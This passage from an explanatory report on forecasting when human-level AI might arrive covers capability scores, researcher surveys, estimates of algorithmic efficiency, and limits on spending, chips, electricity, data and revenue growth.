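| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

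The scale appeals to forecasters because it has an endpoint, which the Epoch Capabilities Index lacks. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher. At that rate, models would gain the remaining 43 points by early 2029.

But memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve between the two models, and they account for 23 of the 43 missing points. Extending each row separately therefore gives no date for reaching 100%. Memory storage means learning new things and keeping them, as an employee does over the first months of a job. A new method could raise that score quickly, but the trend in the total can't predict when someone will find one.

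The total can also miss important progress. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so later mathematical achievements, including the solution of a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, could not raise the score. A model could speed up research enormously while its score stayed at 80%. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not directly predict automation, since it covers what educated people can commonly do and leaves out specialized professional knowledge.

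*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for specifying exactly which people to compare models with, but notes that it doesn't settle whether performance in response to a prompt is enough. A person who does well on tests of planning and memory can usually also notice what needs doing at work and do it. The theory is based on patterns like this among people, and a model may pass the same tests without the other abilities that people who pass them normally have.

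### How much of the distance researchers think is behind them

The economist Robin Hanson had a simpler idea, which was to ask experienced AI researchers how far their own subfield had come in the past 20 years as a fraction of the distance to human level. If the fraction is f and progress continues at the same average rate,

years remaining = 20 × (1 − f) ÷ f

Hanson's own estimate for the areas of AI that Hanson knew best was 5% to 10%, which implies another 180 to 380 years. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied this reasoning to the answers of about 15 experts Hanson asked between 2012 and 2017. The median result was 372 years from 2020.

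In 2016, AI Impacts also asked machine learning researchers a similar question, about progress over the time each had worked in their subfield. The 107 usable answers gave a median of only 36 years from 2020. Much of the difference seems to come from experience. The eight people with at least 20 years in their subfield gave answers implying 142 years, compared with 24 for those with less than ten years. Newcomers may overrate recent progress, or progress may have sped up, so that people who arrived later saw a faster average rate.

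The method assumes that this average rate will continue, but 67% of the researchers in the 2016 survey thought progress in their subfield was accelerating. Acceleration can greatly shorten the time remaining. Suppose a field covers 10% of the distance in 20 years. At a constant rate, the rest would take 180 years. If the rate had been doubling every five years and continued to do so, the rest would take 16 years.

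Small fractions also make the forecast unreliable. Changing an answer from 1% to 2% removes 1,000 years from the forecast, and people probably can't tell those two apart. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* records answers of less than 1% for robotic grasping and less than 0.5% for explanations that people can understand. The 2013 answer for natural language processing was 20%, which implied human-level performance in 2093. That date now looks much too late.

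AI Impacts also had to assume that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. But human-level AI might need only a few subfields, or it might need one that doesn't exist yet. The answers weren't entirely consistent. Researchers who gave their subfield as all of machine learning or deep learning implied an earlier date than those who named a narrow part of it, even though reaching human level in the whole field should include reaching it in each part.

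In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an undated piece written when GPT-3 was news, Hanson put the median date for human-level AI at about 2150. Hanson, who had left graduate school for AI research in 1983 believing that human-level AI was near, also wrote that people are "quite bad at judging distances in this terrain". That is an equally good reason to distrust excited reactions to new models and experts' estimates of the fraction of the distance to human-level AI already covered.

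### How definitions move survey dates

In surveys that ask for a date, the threshold depends on how the question is worded. Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would become fully automatable by 2116.

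Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap partly to deployment, since employers may take a long time to adopt what machines can do. But "automatable" suggests a question about what is possible, and the wording of the other milestone, as given in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, included an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do nearly every occupation too. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the wording. People may imagine a list of separate tasks when asked about tasks, but a surgeon or a head teacher when asked about occupations. Quoting either date alone gives a false impression of what researchers believe.

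The Forecasting Research Institute used a more detailed definition in its survey of April and May 2026. The AI must be commercially available, and its running cost can be at most five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. A single stubborn occupation could delay this milestone for years after AI had taken over most office work. (A footnote in the institute's summary describes the milestone differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is harder in any one task but allows more exceptions.)

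The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records on earlier forecasting questions. These dates are for when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does. They also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 falls to 40% (50% of 80%). Their 75% date was 2065, so their median without the assumption would be somewhere in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different questions.

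These dates are decades later than those in the constant-rate example, but the definition doesn't explain the whole difference. The panel also forecast when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours on METR's software tasks. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. When the survey opened, the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours, 2.4 doublings short of eight. Even at seven months per doubling, models would reach eight hours in September 2027. The threshold in this question was a number of hours, so the experts either expected growth to slow or weren't extrapolating the trend.

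## How spending enters the trend

A trend in points or doublings per year continues only while the inputs behind it keep growing. To predict what would happen if one input stopped growing, a forecaster has to know how much of the progress came from spending, how much from better chips and how much from better methods.

Economists have a similar problem when they explain why a country's output has grown. In growth accounting, they estimate how much of the growth came from extra workers and machines and attribute the rest to productivity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that AI researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress in the same way, as the gain in capability that extra training compute doesn't explain. This remainder includes everything the researchers didn't measure separately, such as better training data.

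### Growth rates add in logarithms

In the simplest accounts,

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

If each factor grows at a steady rate, the yearly growth factors multiply. Their logarithms add, so a forecaster can say what share of the growth each input supplies. 80,000 Hours gives growth rates for four inputs:

| Input | Yearly growth | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
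|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 2.5× | 0.398 | 36% |
| Chip processing power | 1.3× | 0.114 | 10% |
| Better adaptation of chips to AI | 1.3× | 0.114 | 10% |
| Algorithms | 3× | 0.477 | 43% |
| All together | 12.7× | 1.103 | 100% |

If developers kept annual training spending constant while the other three inputs kept growing, effective compute would grow 5.1-fold a year instead of 12.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is 64% of the old pace, so a gain that used to take a year would take about 19 months.

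According to newer figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year, training costs grow 3.5-fold, and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. The last two figures multiply to 5.2, which roughly accounts for the growth in compute, though the figures cover different periods. With the threefold figure for algorithms unchanged, effective compute grows almost 16-fold a year, and spending supplies 46% of that growth. If spending stopped growing, the pace would fall to 54% of its current rate.

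For the Epoch Capabilities Index, that could mean a rise of 7.6 points a year instead of 14. The trend would then reach 200 in early 2031 instead of early 2029. This assumes that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and that progress slows as soon as spending does. There may be a delay, though. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Redwood Research guessed that AI progress would slow perhaps two or three years after compute growth did.

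The accounts also leave out the cost of researchers' salaries and of the experiments that precede a training run, though both contribute to better algorithms. AI systems that do some of the research would be a further input. 80,000 Hours expects slower growth in compute to slow algorithmic progress too, because researchers would be able to run fewer experiments. The 54% and 64% figures are therefore too high if the whole research budget, not just the budget for training runs, stops growing.

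Developers can also speed up progress for a while by changing what they spend compute on. Reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now uses most of it. If its share rose from 1% to 50% in two years while total training compute grew fivefold a year, then compute for reinforcement learning grew 1,250-fold, or about 35-fold a year. Once reinforcement learning uses half the total, its compute can't grow much faster than the total for long. A forecaster who extends the trend of those two years assumes that developers will find another small but productive use of compute to expand.

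### Estimating algorithmic efficiency

The threefold figure for algorithms comes mostly from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, including each model's size, amount of training text, publication date and error in predicting standard passages. They then took Hoffmann's formula for the loss and replaced the numbers of parameters and tokens with "effective" numbers:

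effective parameters = N × e^(a × years)

effective tokens = D × e^(b × years)

Here a and b are the rates at which newer methods make better use of parameters and tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b even if developers use no more parameters or tokens. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective tokens every 12, effective compute would double every eight months.

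The best fit gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is growth of about 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The trend implies a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms between 2014 and 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it supplied a little under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute. But Ho and colleagues warned that they did not directly observe a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, in their data.

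A bigger difficulty is that newer models were also larger, which makes it hard to tell how much of their improvement came from newer methods. The fit also assumes that everyone publishing on the same date has equally good methods. Parker Whitfill objected that this assumption is false and could bias the estimated growth rate, perhaps making it as much as nine times too high. Ho later called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

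The main alternative is to pick a level of capability and track the smallest amount of training compute that has reached it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) did this for models from 2023 to 2025 and found that the required compute typically fell 16-fold each year, or 60-fold with the analyst's preferred weighting of capability levels. This approach relies on few models and can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or 244 million-fold, over a year.

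Catch-up progress is also different from the progress to new levels of ability that a projection to AGI must estimate. A developer can train a small model on a larger model's output, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing level of ability, but it requires an existing stronger model, so it can't by itself produce the first model at a new level.

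Ho's best guess in 2026 was that training efficiency improved about tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. Ho also had doubts about what such a number measures. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly progress would make the newer model about a million times more efficient to train, but their designs don't look different enough to explain that.

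### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They removed one improvement at a time from a small transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the compute.

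They also compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. At small scale, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, together made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the improvements must overlap.

The picture changed as they used more compute, because the transformer's loss fell faster than the LSTM's. By Epoch AI's reading of their curves, the transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023, and found

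352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

Switching to transformers accounts for the factor of 352, adopting Hoffmann's split between model size and training text for the 3.7, and everything else for the 2.6. The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total, measured in logarithms.

If this is right, researchers can measure algorithmic progress even when nobody is inventing anything. If developers keep the same transformer design and train it with more compute every year, its efficiency relative to LSTMs improves by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer from the start of the period stays fixed. The trend that researchers attribute to algorithms would then be partly another effect of spending.

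Without growth in spending, progress would slow more if algorithmic progress also depends on growth in compute. In 80,000 Hours' figures, compute would grow 1.7-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold, which is 36% of its former pace on a logarithmic scale. Effective compute would grow at 64% of its old pace if algorithmic progress continued unchanged, but at about 40% if 88% of algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion as compute.

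That is probably too pessimistic. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude, enough for a small error in the slope to make a large difference. The experiments also left out better data and reinforcement learning. Ho noted that models had improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if nearly all gains depend on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats it as conclusively shown that multiplying compute by a single efficiency factor is the wrong model. The evidence makes this calculation look doubtful, but it doesn't show how large the error is at the scale of current language models.

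Better data could explain some of the missing progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published training methods and public text collections, each spanning seven years. At 10^19 operations, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text helped as much as 12 times the compute, and updating the training methods helped as much as 3.7 times. Updating both together gave only a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, overstating the total as it did in Gundlach's experiments.

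Patel and Han think the data gains may be smaller for large models, which have the capacity to learn from both mediocre and good text. They also think new methods mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a test on small models can't show.

The importance of spending varies a lot across these estimates. This table combines each one with Epoch AI's newer figures for training costs and chips:

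| Source | Algorithmic efficiency per year | Spending's share of growth | Pace if spending stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 60% | 40% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 52% | 48% |
| Ho and colleagues | about 3× | 46% | 54% |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | 10× | 32% | 68% |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | 28% to 22% | 72% to 78% |

The figures in the last column are based on algorithms continuing to improve at the same rate, so they are too high where the gains from better algorithms depend on scale. The MIRI row is the least relevant to AGI because it measures catching up to existing capabilities.

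### Small gains may not compound

Even if the yearly rate is right, compounding it over many years may mislead a forecaster. In an online discussion of 80,000 Hours' figures, one commenter argued that many improvements help only with particular abilities or rely on data that runs out in larger training runs, and that others look impressive partway through training but disappear by the end. The commenter guessed that only about 1.5-fold growth a year persists over many orders of magnitude. Over ten years, that rate gives a 58-fold gain, compared with 59,000-fold for threefold annual growth.

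*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) similarly argues that engineering improvements are limited. Engineers can make a program use more of a chip's capacity, but never more than 100%. They can store a model's weights less precisely to save memory, but each weight still needs at least one bit. Such work might make a crude early version 20 times faster, but it can't keep providing a tenfold gain every two years.

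Some of these improvements may also be counted twice, once as better software and once as compute. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and falls to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate. When its engineers get usage back to 60%, they may call this a 1.5-fold gain from better software. But an estimate of the company's compute based on its number of chips and a normal 60% usage already includes that gain.

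The same essay tests its account on nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later. The essay offers a rough breakdown of the 600-fold fall:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (better data) = 600

Only the breakdown of the total is a guess. Excluding the hardware's contribution, the total gain is 100-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. That is well below threefold a year, but the model was very small, so gains that depend on scale would hardly appear. Nobody has published a comparable test at the scale of the leading models, because training a deliberately outdated model that large would be very expensive.

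### Diminishing returns

Growth accounting measures how fast effective compute grows, but not how much the models improve as a result. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by Toby Ord, argues that the return on compute is remarkably poor. OpenAI's chart of o1's results on a mathematics contest shows accuracy rising in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying compute by the same factor, which meant adding a larger amount each time. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the model before, an increase from which people would usually expect a visible improvement.

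Ord also rewrites Kaplan's compute law in terms of accuracy, defined as one divided by the loss. Accuracy then grows as the twentieth root of compute, so doubling it takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. In Ord's account, better algorithms divide the compute needed for any given accuracy by about three each year, but each doubling of accuracy still multiplies the compute needed by about a million.

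Kaplan's law, in which compute grows as the twentieth power of the reduction in loss, overstates the compute needed because it ignores the irreducible loss. But even under Hoffmann's formula, halving the reducible loss takes a 90-fold increase in compute. The forecaster's choice of measure also matters, since the same models can show steady gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index and repeated doublings in time horizon.

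The essay accepts that real-world value may grow much faster than technical scores. In an example from 80,000 Hours, booking a hotel might take an AI agent 20 steps. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task 12% of the time. If its score on single steps rises to 99%, it completes the task 82% of the time, which can turn a useless product into one that people pay for.

Revenue gives some evidence of this. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, and that OpenAI's roughly tripled in the year to August 2026, to over $40 billion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that spending on compute grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. So Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its compute spending usually does, while OpenAI's grew at about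 the same rate. Not all of this revenue growth reflects better models, because customers take time to adopt products that already work.

The reply to Ord, that usefulness is growing rapidly, helps explain why companies keep increasing their spending, but rapidly growing usefulness doesn't reduce the amount of compute that the next improvement requires. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* (2026), Ord summarized the position as steady gains "coming from exponentially increasing inputs" and predicted an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onward. Investors could delay that slowdown for as long as they keep paying.

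### Paying more to run a model

Developers and users can also pay for better results after training by letting a model reason for longer. OpenAI showed that o1's accuracy on programming problems kept rising as it reasoned for up to 100 times longer than normal. 80,000 Hours suggests that a user could get an answer two years early by paying 100,000 times more, so a 2026 model might answer a question for $100,000 that a 2028 model will answer for $1.

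The two-year figure is a rough conversion from a 2023 Epoch AI estimate that letting a model reason 100,000 times longer could help as much as using 100 to 1,000 times more training compute. At 12.7-fold growth in effective compute a year, that is 1.8 to 2.7 years of progress. Few users would pay for that much reasoning on an ordinary question, but a company might for an important engineering problem.

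Results achieved early by spending more per task can mislead a forecaster. Suppose one year's record comes from a model that costs $1 per task to run, and the next year's from a model that costs $100. The trend then reflects both better models and higher spending. If spending per task stops rising, the trend will slow even if models keep improving at the same rate.

Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asked whether costs were rising along with METR's time horizons. Over seven years, the models had grown about 4,000-fold in size and used about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Together, these increases would make each task take 400 million times as much computation, before any savings from more efficient methods. Rising costs wouldn't matter much if they rose no faster than task length. If tasks became three times as long each year and cost three times as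 much, an AI would still cost the same per hour of human work it replaced. If they cost six times as much, the hourly cost would double every year, and the longest tasks could eventually cost more than hiring a person to do them. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially.

A reply using METR's data, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, reached the opposite conclusion. It calculated the ratio of each leading model's cost to a person's cost for tasks at the model's 50% horizon, and found that the ratio had not risen from one model to the next. Among tasks the models completed, the ratio was also no higher for longer ones.

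The reply also recalculated the trend with a cap on spending. Horizons still doubled about every three months, even when a model could spend only 1/32 of the human cost on each task. This is the strongest evidence in the dispute, because the cap should have slowed the trend sharply if rising spending per task had been driving it. It suggests that forecasters can extend METR's trend without assuming that users will pay more and more per task, and that any extra spending would bring the dates forward. But the cap applies only to running the models, and developers still had to spend more each year to train them.

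Training and running models also compete for chips. In June 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing three- to fourfold a year. Demand appeared to be growing about tenfold. In November, Epoch AI gave a somewhat better figure for agents, estimating that the capacity to run them had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole. If demand keeps growing faster than supply, developers will have to raise prices, ration use, or run models on chips they could have used for training.

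## How long spending and computing power can keep growing

Developers can delay a slowdown as long as they can raise more money each year and turn it into more computing power. The money comes from customers, investors and lenders. Using it well also requires chip factories, power plants, training data and researchers, which take longer to expand than budgets do.

### Revenue and borrowing

Anthropic's revenue was just over $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Lipschultz and Metz, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*, 2026). In November, Fortune reported from the company's securities filing that third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up 47% from the second quarter. Growth in the second quarter had been 144%. Anthropic is still growing faster than the 32% a quarter needed to triple revenue in a year, but another slowdown of the same size would put it far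 below that rate.

The filing also shows an operating loss of $567 million and about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. If spread evenly over ten years, those commitments would still cost more each year than Anthropic now earns.

Lenders have so far been willing to bet on that growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, much of it arranged before revenue jumped in 2026. About $35 billion pays for Google-designed chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years, and $15 billion for five data centres. The chip company Broadcom will cover most of the chip lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gives similar backing for the data centres' rent. Most of the lenders with Broadcom's backing, who are also repaid first, accept 5.75% interest, while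 those with neither protection get 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on growth.

But only $4.5 billion of the chip debt lacks Broadcom's guarantee, so the deal is better evidence of confidence in Broadcom than in Anthropic. Broadcom and Google also profit from the AI boom, so if demand for AI collapsed, they would lose sales just as lenders called on their guarantees.

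The largest cloud companies are closer to a spending limit. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their AI capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. If they held spending constant, the computing power they buy each year would grow by only 30% to 50% a year, as chips improve.

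The Information argues that capital is already the main bottleneck, in an article about a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI chips. Smaller companies like these probably run short of credit well before Google or Microsoft does. The article cites a McKinsey projection that data centres could need 156 gigawatts by 2030, at a cost approaching $7 trillion. (At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion up front per gigawatt, the cost would be about $6 trillion.)

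### Chips and the factories that make them

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the AI computing capacity sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, down from about sixfold growth in 2023. Some signs point to further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Growth in the total computing capacity in use slows more gradually than growth in chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year for a long time and then stayed flat, and nobody retired old chips, the total would still grow by 60% in the first flat year, 38% in the second and 27% in the third.

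According to Epoch AI, shortages of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit, held back chip makers in 2025. The next bottleneck may be the processors themselves. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips. Its most advanced factories used to make mostly phone chips, which left room for AI chip output to grow much faster than the factories did. 80,000 Hours reports that AI chips now take about half of those factories' capacity, so their share can double only once more.

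After that, growth will depend on new factories, which need lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. 80,000 Hours thinks that even at full stretch, ASML might produce only enough machines for world chip production to grow 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, computing power would grow

1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56

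or roughly 1.5-fold a year, compared with three- to fivefold recently. The 20% figure relies on remarks by an industry analyst, Dylan Patel, and a similar forecast by the AI Futures Project, so it is an informed guess. TSMC has invested only $150 billion over the past five years, and customers with trillions of dollars in revenue could pay for much more.

They would still have to wait. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, an analysis from 2025, estimates how long each scale of investment takes to produce usable computing power:

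| What the developer needs | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

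Investors usually want to see returns from one expansion before they pay for the next, so growth slows when those returns take longer to arrive. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing power around 2030. Accounting for the longer waits moved the projected date to about 2035, though Epoch AI thought the effect might be only half as strong.

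OpenAI's spending has not slowed yet. Its president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But this is weak evidence about whether long waits will slow spending, because the longest ones start at several times that scale.

### Growth that can't be repeated

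Part of the recent growth came from reallocating existing resources. TSMC shifted production from phone chips to AI chips, and AI developers shifted training compute to reinforcement learning, which now uses most of it. Neither share can exceed 100%, so each shift can provide at most about one more doubling, equivalent to nine months of growth in chip sales.

The leading developers have also been taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If their computing power grows fourfold a year while the world's total grows threefold, a 20% share will double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five. After that, their computing power can hardly grow faster than the total.

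To keep up fourfold growth from then on, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Just doubling it each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of today's world economy. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Longer training runs have also contributed to the growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found that compute had been growing 4.8-fold a year and the length of runs 1.4-fold. If the length had stayed the same, compute would have grown only 3.4-fold a year. Runs much longer than a year are unlikely, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods could finish first.

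Hardware data give almost the same figure. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, compares the 24,000 chips that OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips planned for a single site in 2026. That would be a 160-fold increase in raw computing power over four years, or 3.55-fold a year. For training compute to keep growing fivefold a year, training runs would therefore have to get longer or construction would have to speed up.

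### Electricity

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. 80,000 Hours estimates that if chip sales stay at their current level, AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028. Another tenfold increase by 2030 would take 40% or more. The United States would have to build many more power plants, which regulation or a shortage of skilled workers could hinder.

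The price of electricity matters much less than the time it takes to build power plants. Epoch AI puts the annual operating costs of a one-gigawatt data centre at $0.9 billion. Even if all of that went on electricity and the price tripled, the extra $1.8 billion a year would be less than 5% of the $38 billion it costs to build and equip the site. Developers can therefore afford expensive sources of power, but large American plants have historically taken two to six years to build.

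More efficient chips help. OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled their power capacity in 2025, while their computing power grew about fourfold.

### Data and researchers

The web contains about 500 trillion words of unique text, and Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* projected that this amount would grow by only 50% by 2030. Under Hoffmann's recipe, training text should grow with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold each year, text should grow 2.2-fold each year. A developer that used 20 trillion words today would need all 500 trillion in four years, and would run out sooner if much of the web's text is too low in quality to use. Images, audio and video might triple the supply, which would be enough for another 16 months of growth.

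Reinforcement learning avoids much of this problem when answers are easy to check. A model can attempt 100,000 mathematics problems, and the developer can train the next model on the correct solutions. Such data is much harder to produce for a business strategy that takes years to succeed or fail. 80,000 Hours lists this as one reason progress could disappoint, since models might have to spend years in real workplaces to gather the experience they need.

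Each new improvement in algorithms tends to be harder to find than the last, so steady progress takes more and more researchers. *Trends in economic inputs to AI* reports that staff numbers at some leading companies were at least doubling every year. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. Starting from 3,000 people in March 2025, that rate would give about 31,000 in 2030 and 330,000 in 2035. A large company can employ 31,000 people, but there may never be 330,000 who can do useful research at the frontier. 80,000 Hours expects the workforce to keep growing until the end of the decade, with growth then slowing unless AI can replace researchers by that time.

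### From $100 billion to $10 trillion

Higher revenue would help with nearly all of these limits, so some forecasters project revenue directly. Leading developers were earning $100 billion a year in September 2026. If that figure tripled every year, it would pass $10 trillion in late 2030.

80,000 Hours takes AI revenue of $10 trillion as a sign that AI can do most remote work and AGI is close. That is just under a tenth of world output, while white-collar wages make up about a quarter. But revenue is only a loose guide to capability. Customers adopt new technology slowly, so a system that had just reached $10 trillion might be capable of earning several times more. AI might also replace $25 trillion worth of labour and still earn less than $10 trillion, because automation makes the work cheaper.

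Growth sped up from threefold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025. You and Bye put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. It nearly doubled in the first quarter but took about four months to double again. The total is somewhat inflated because Anthropic counts the full price as revenue when customers buy access to its models through a cloud company, while OpenAI counts only its share.

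If revenue kept tripling, it would equal today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye don't consider that a reasonable forecast, but it shows that the trend must either break soon or transform the economy. They also point out that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because more customers would adopt them. A year of fast revenue growth is therefore weak evidence about how much models improved that year.

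Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, relate revenue to AI capability rather than to time. So far, the leading developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They extend this trend to the revenue they think a company would have when it reaches their Automated Coder milestone, which gives them an index score for the milestone. Their model then estimates when AI will reach that score.

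With this method, slower AI progress also means slower revenue growth. Revenue grows 10^(14 ÷ 15), or 8.6-fold, a year if AI progresses at 14 points a year, and 2.9-fold if it progresses at 7. However, the group assumes that revenue is now growing five- to sevenfold a year, because it expects Anthropic's recent tenfold growth to slow.

Lifland and colleagues give more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. It is hard to say how much revenue corresponds to the milestone, and revenue can also rise because a developer increases its profit margin or uses more of its chips to serve customers. Kokotajlo got similar dates from revenue, time horizons and programmer speed-up, and found this reassuring. But the forecasters chose the inputs by judgment and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. After other adjustments, Lifland and colleagues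 gave median dates for the milestone of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The title of a newer AI Futures Project update, from 10 November, says an "intelligence explosion" looks likely in 2027.

80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which AI automates most well-defined computer work but remains poor at long, messy projects. Revenue would stop growing once customers had all the AI they wanted for the well-defined work. Free models would catch up and reduce profits, and developers could no longer pay for larger training runs. A recession, a war over Taiwan or strict regulation could also cut investment, even if models were still improving.

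### How slower compute growth would affect time horizons

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected that limits on compute would somewhat slow the growth of time horizons, and that more investment in algorithms would partly make up for it. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker calculated how large the slowdown could be.

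In their model, a time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Researchers improve efficiency by running experiments, which also take compute. If compute grows more slowly, both factors therefore grow more slowly, and

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

where all growth rates are logarithmic. Halving the growth rate of compute doubles the time horizons take to double.

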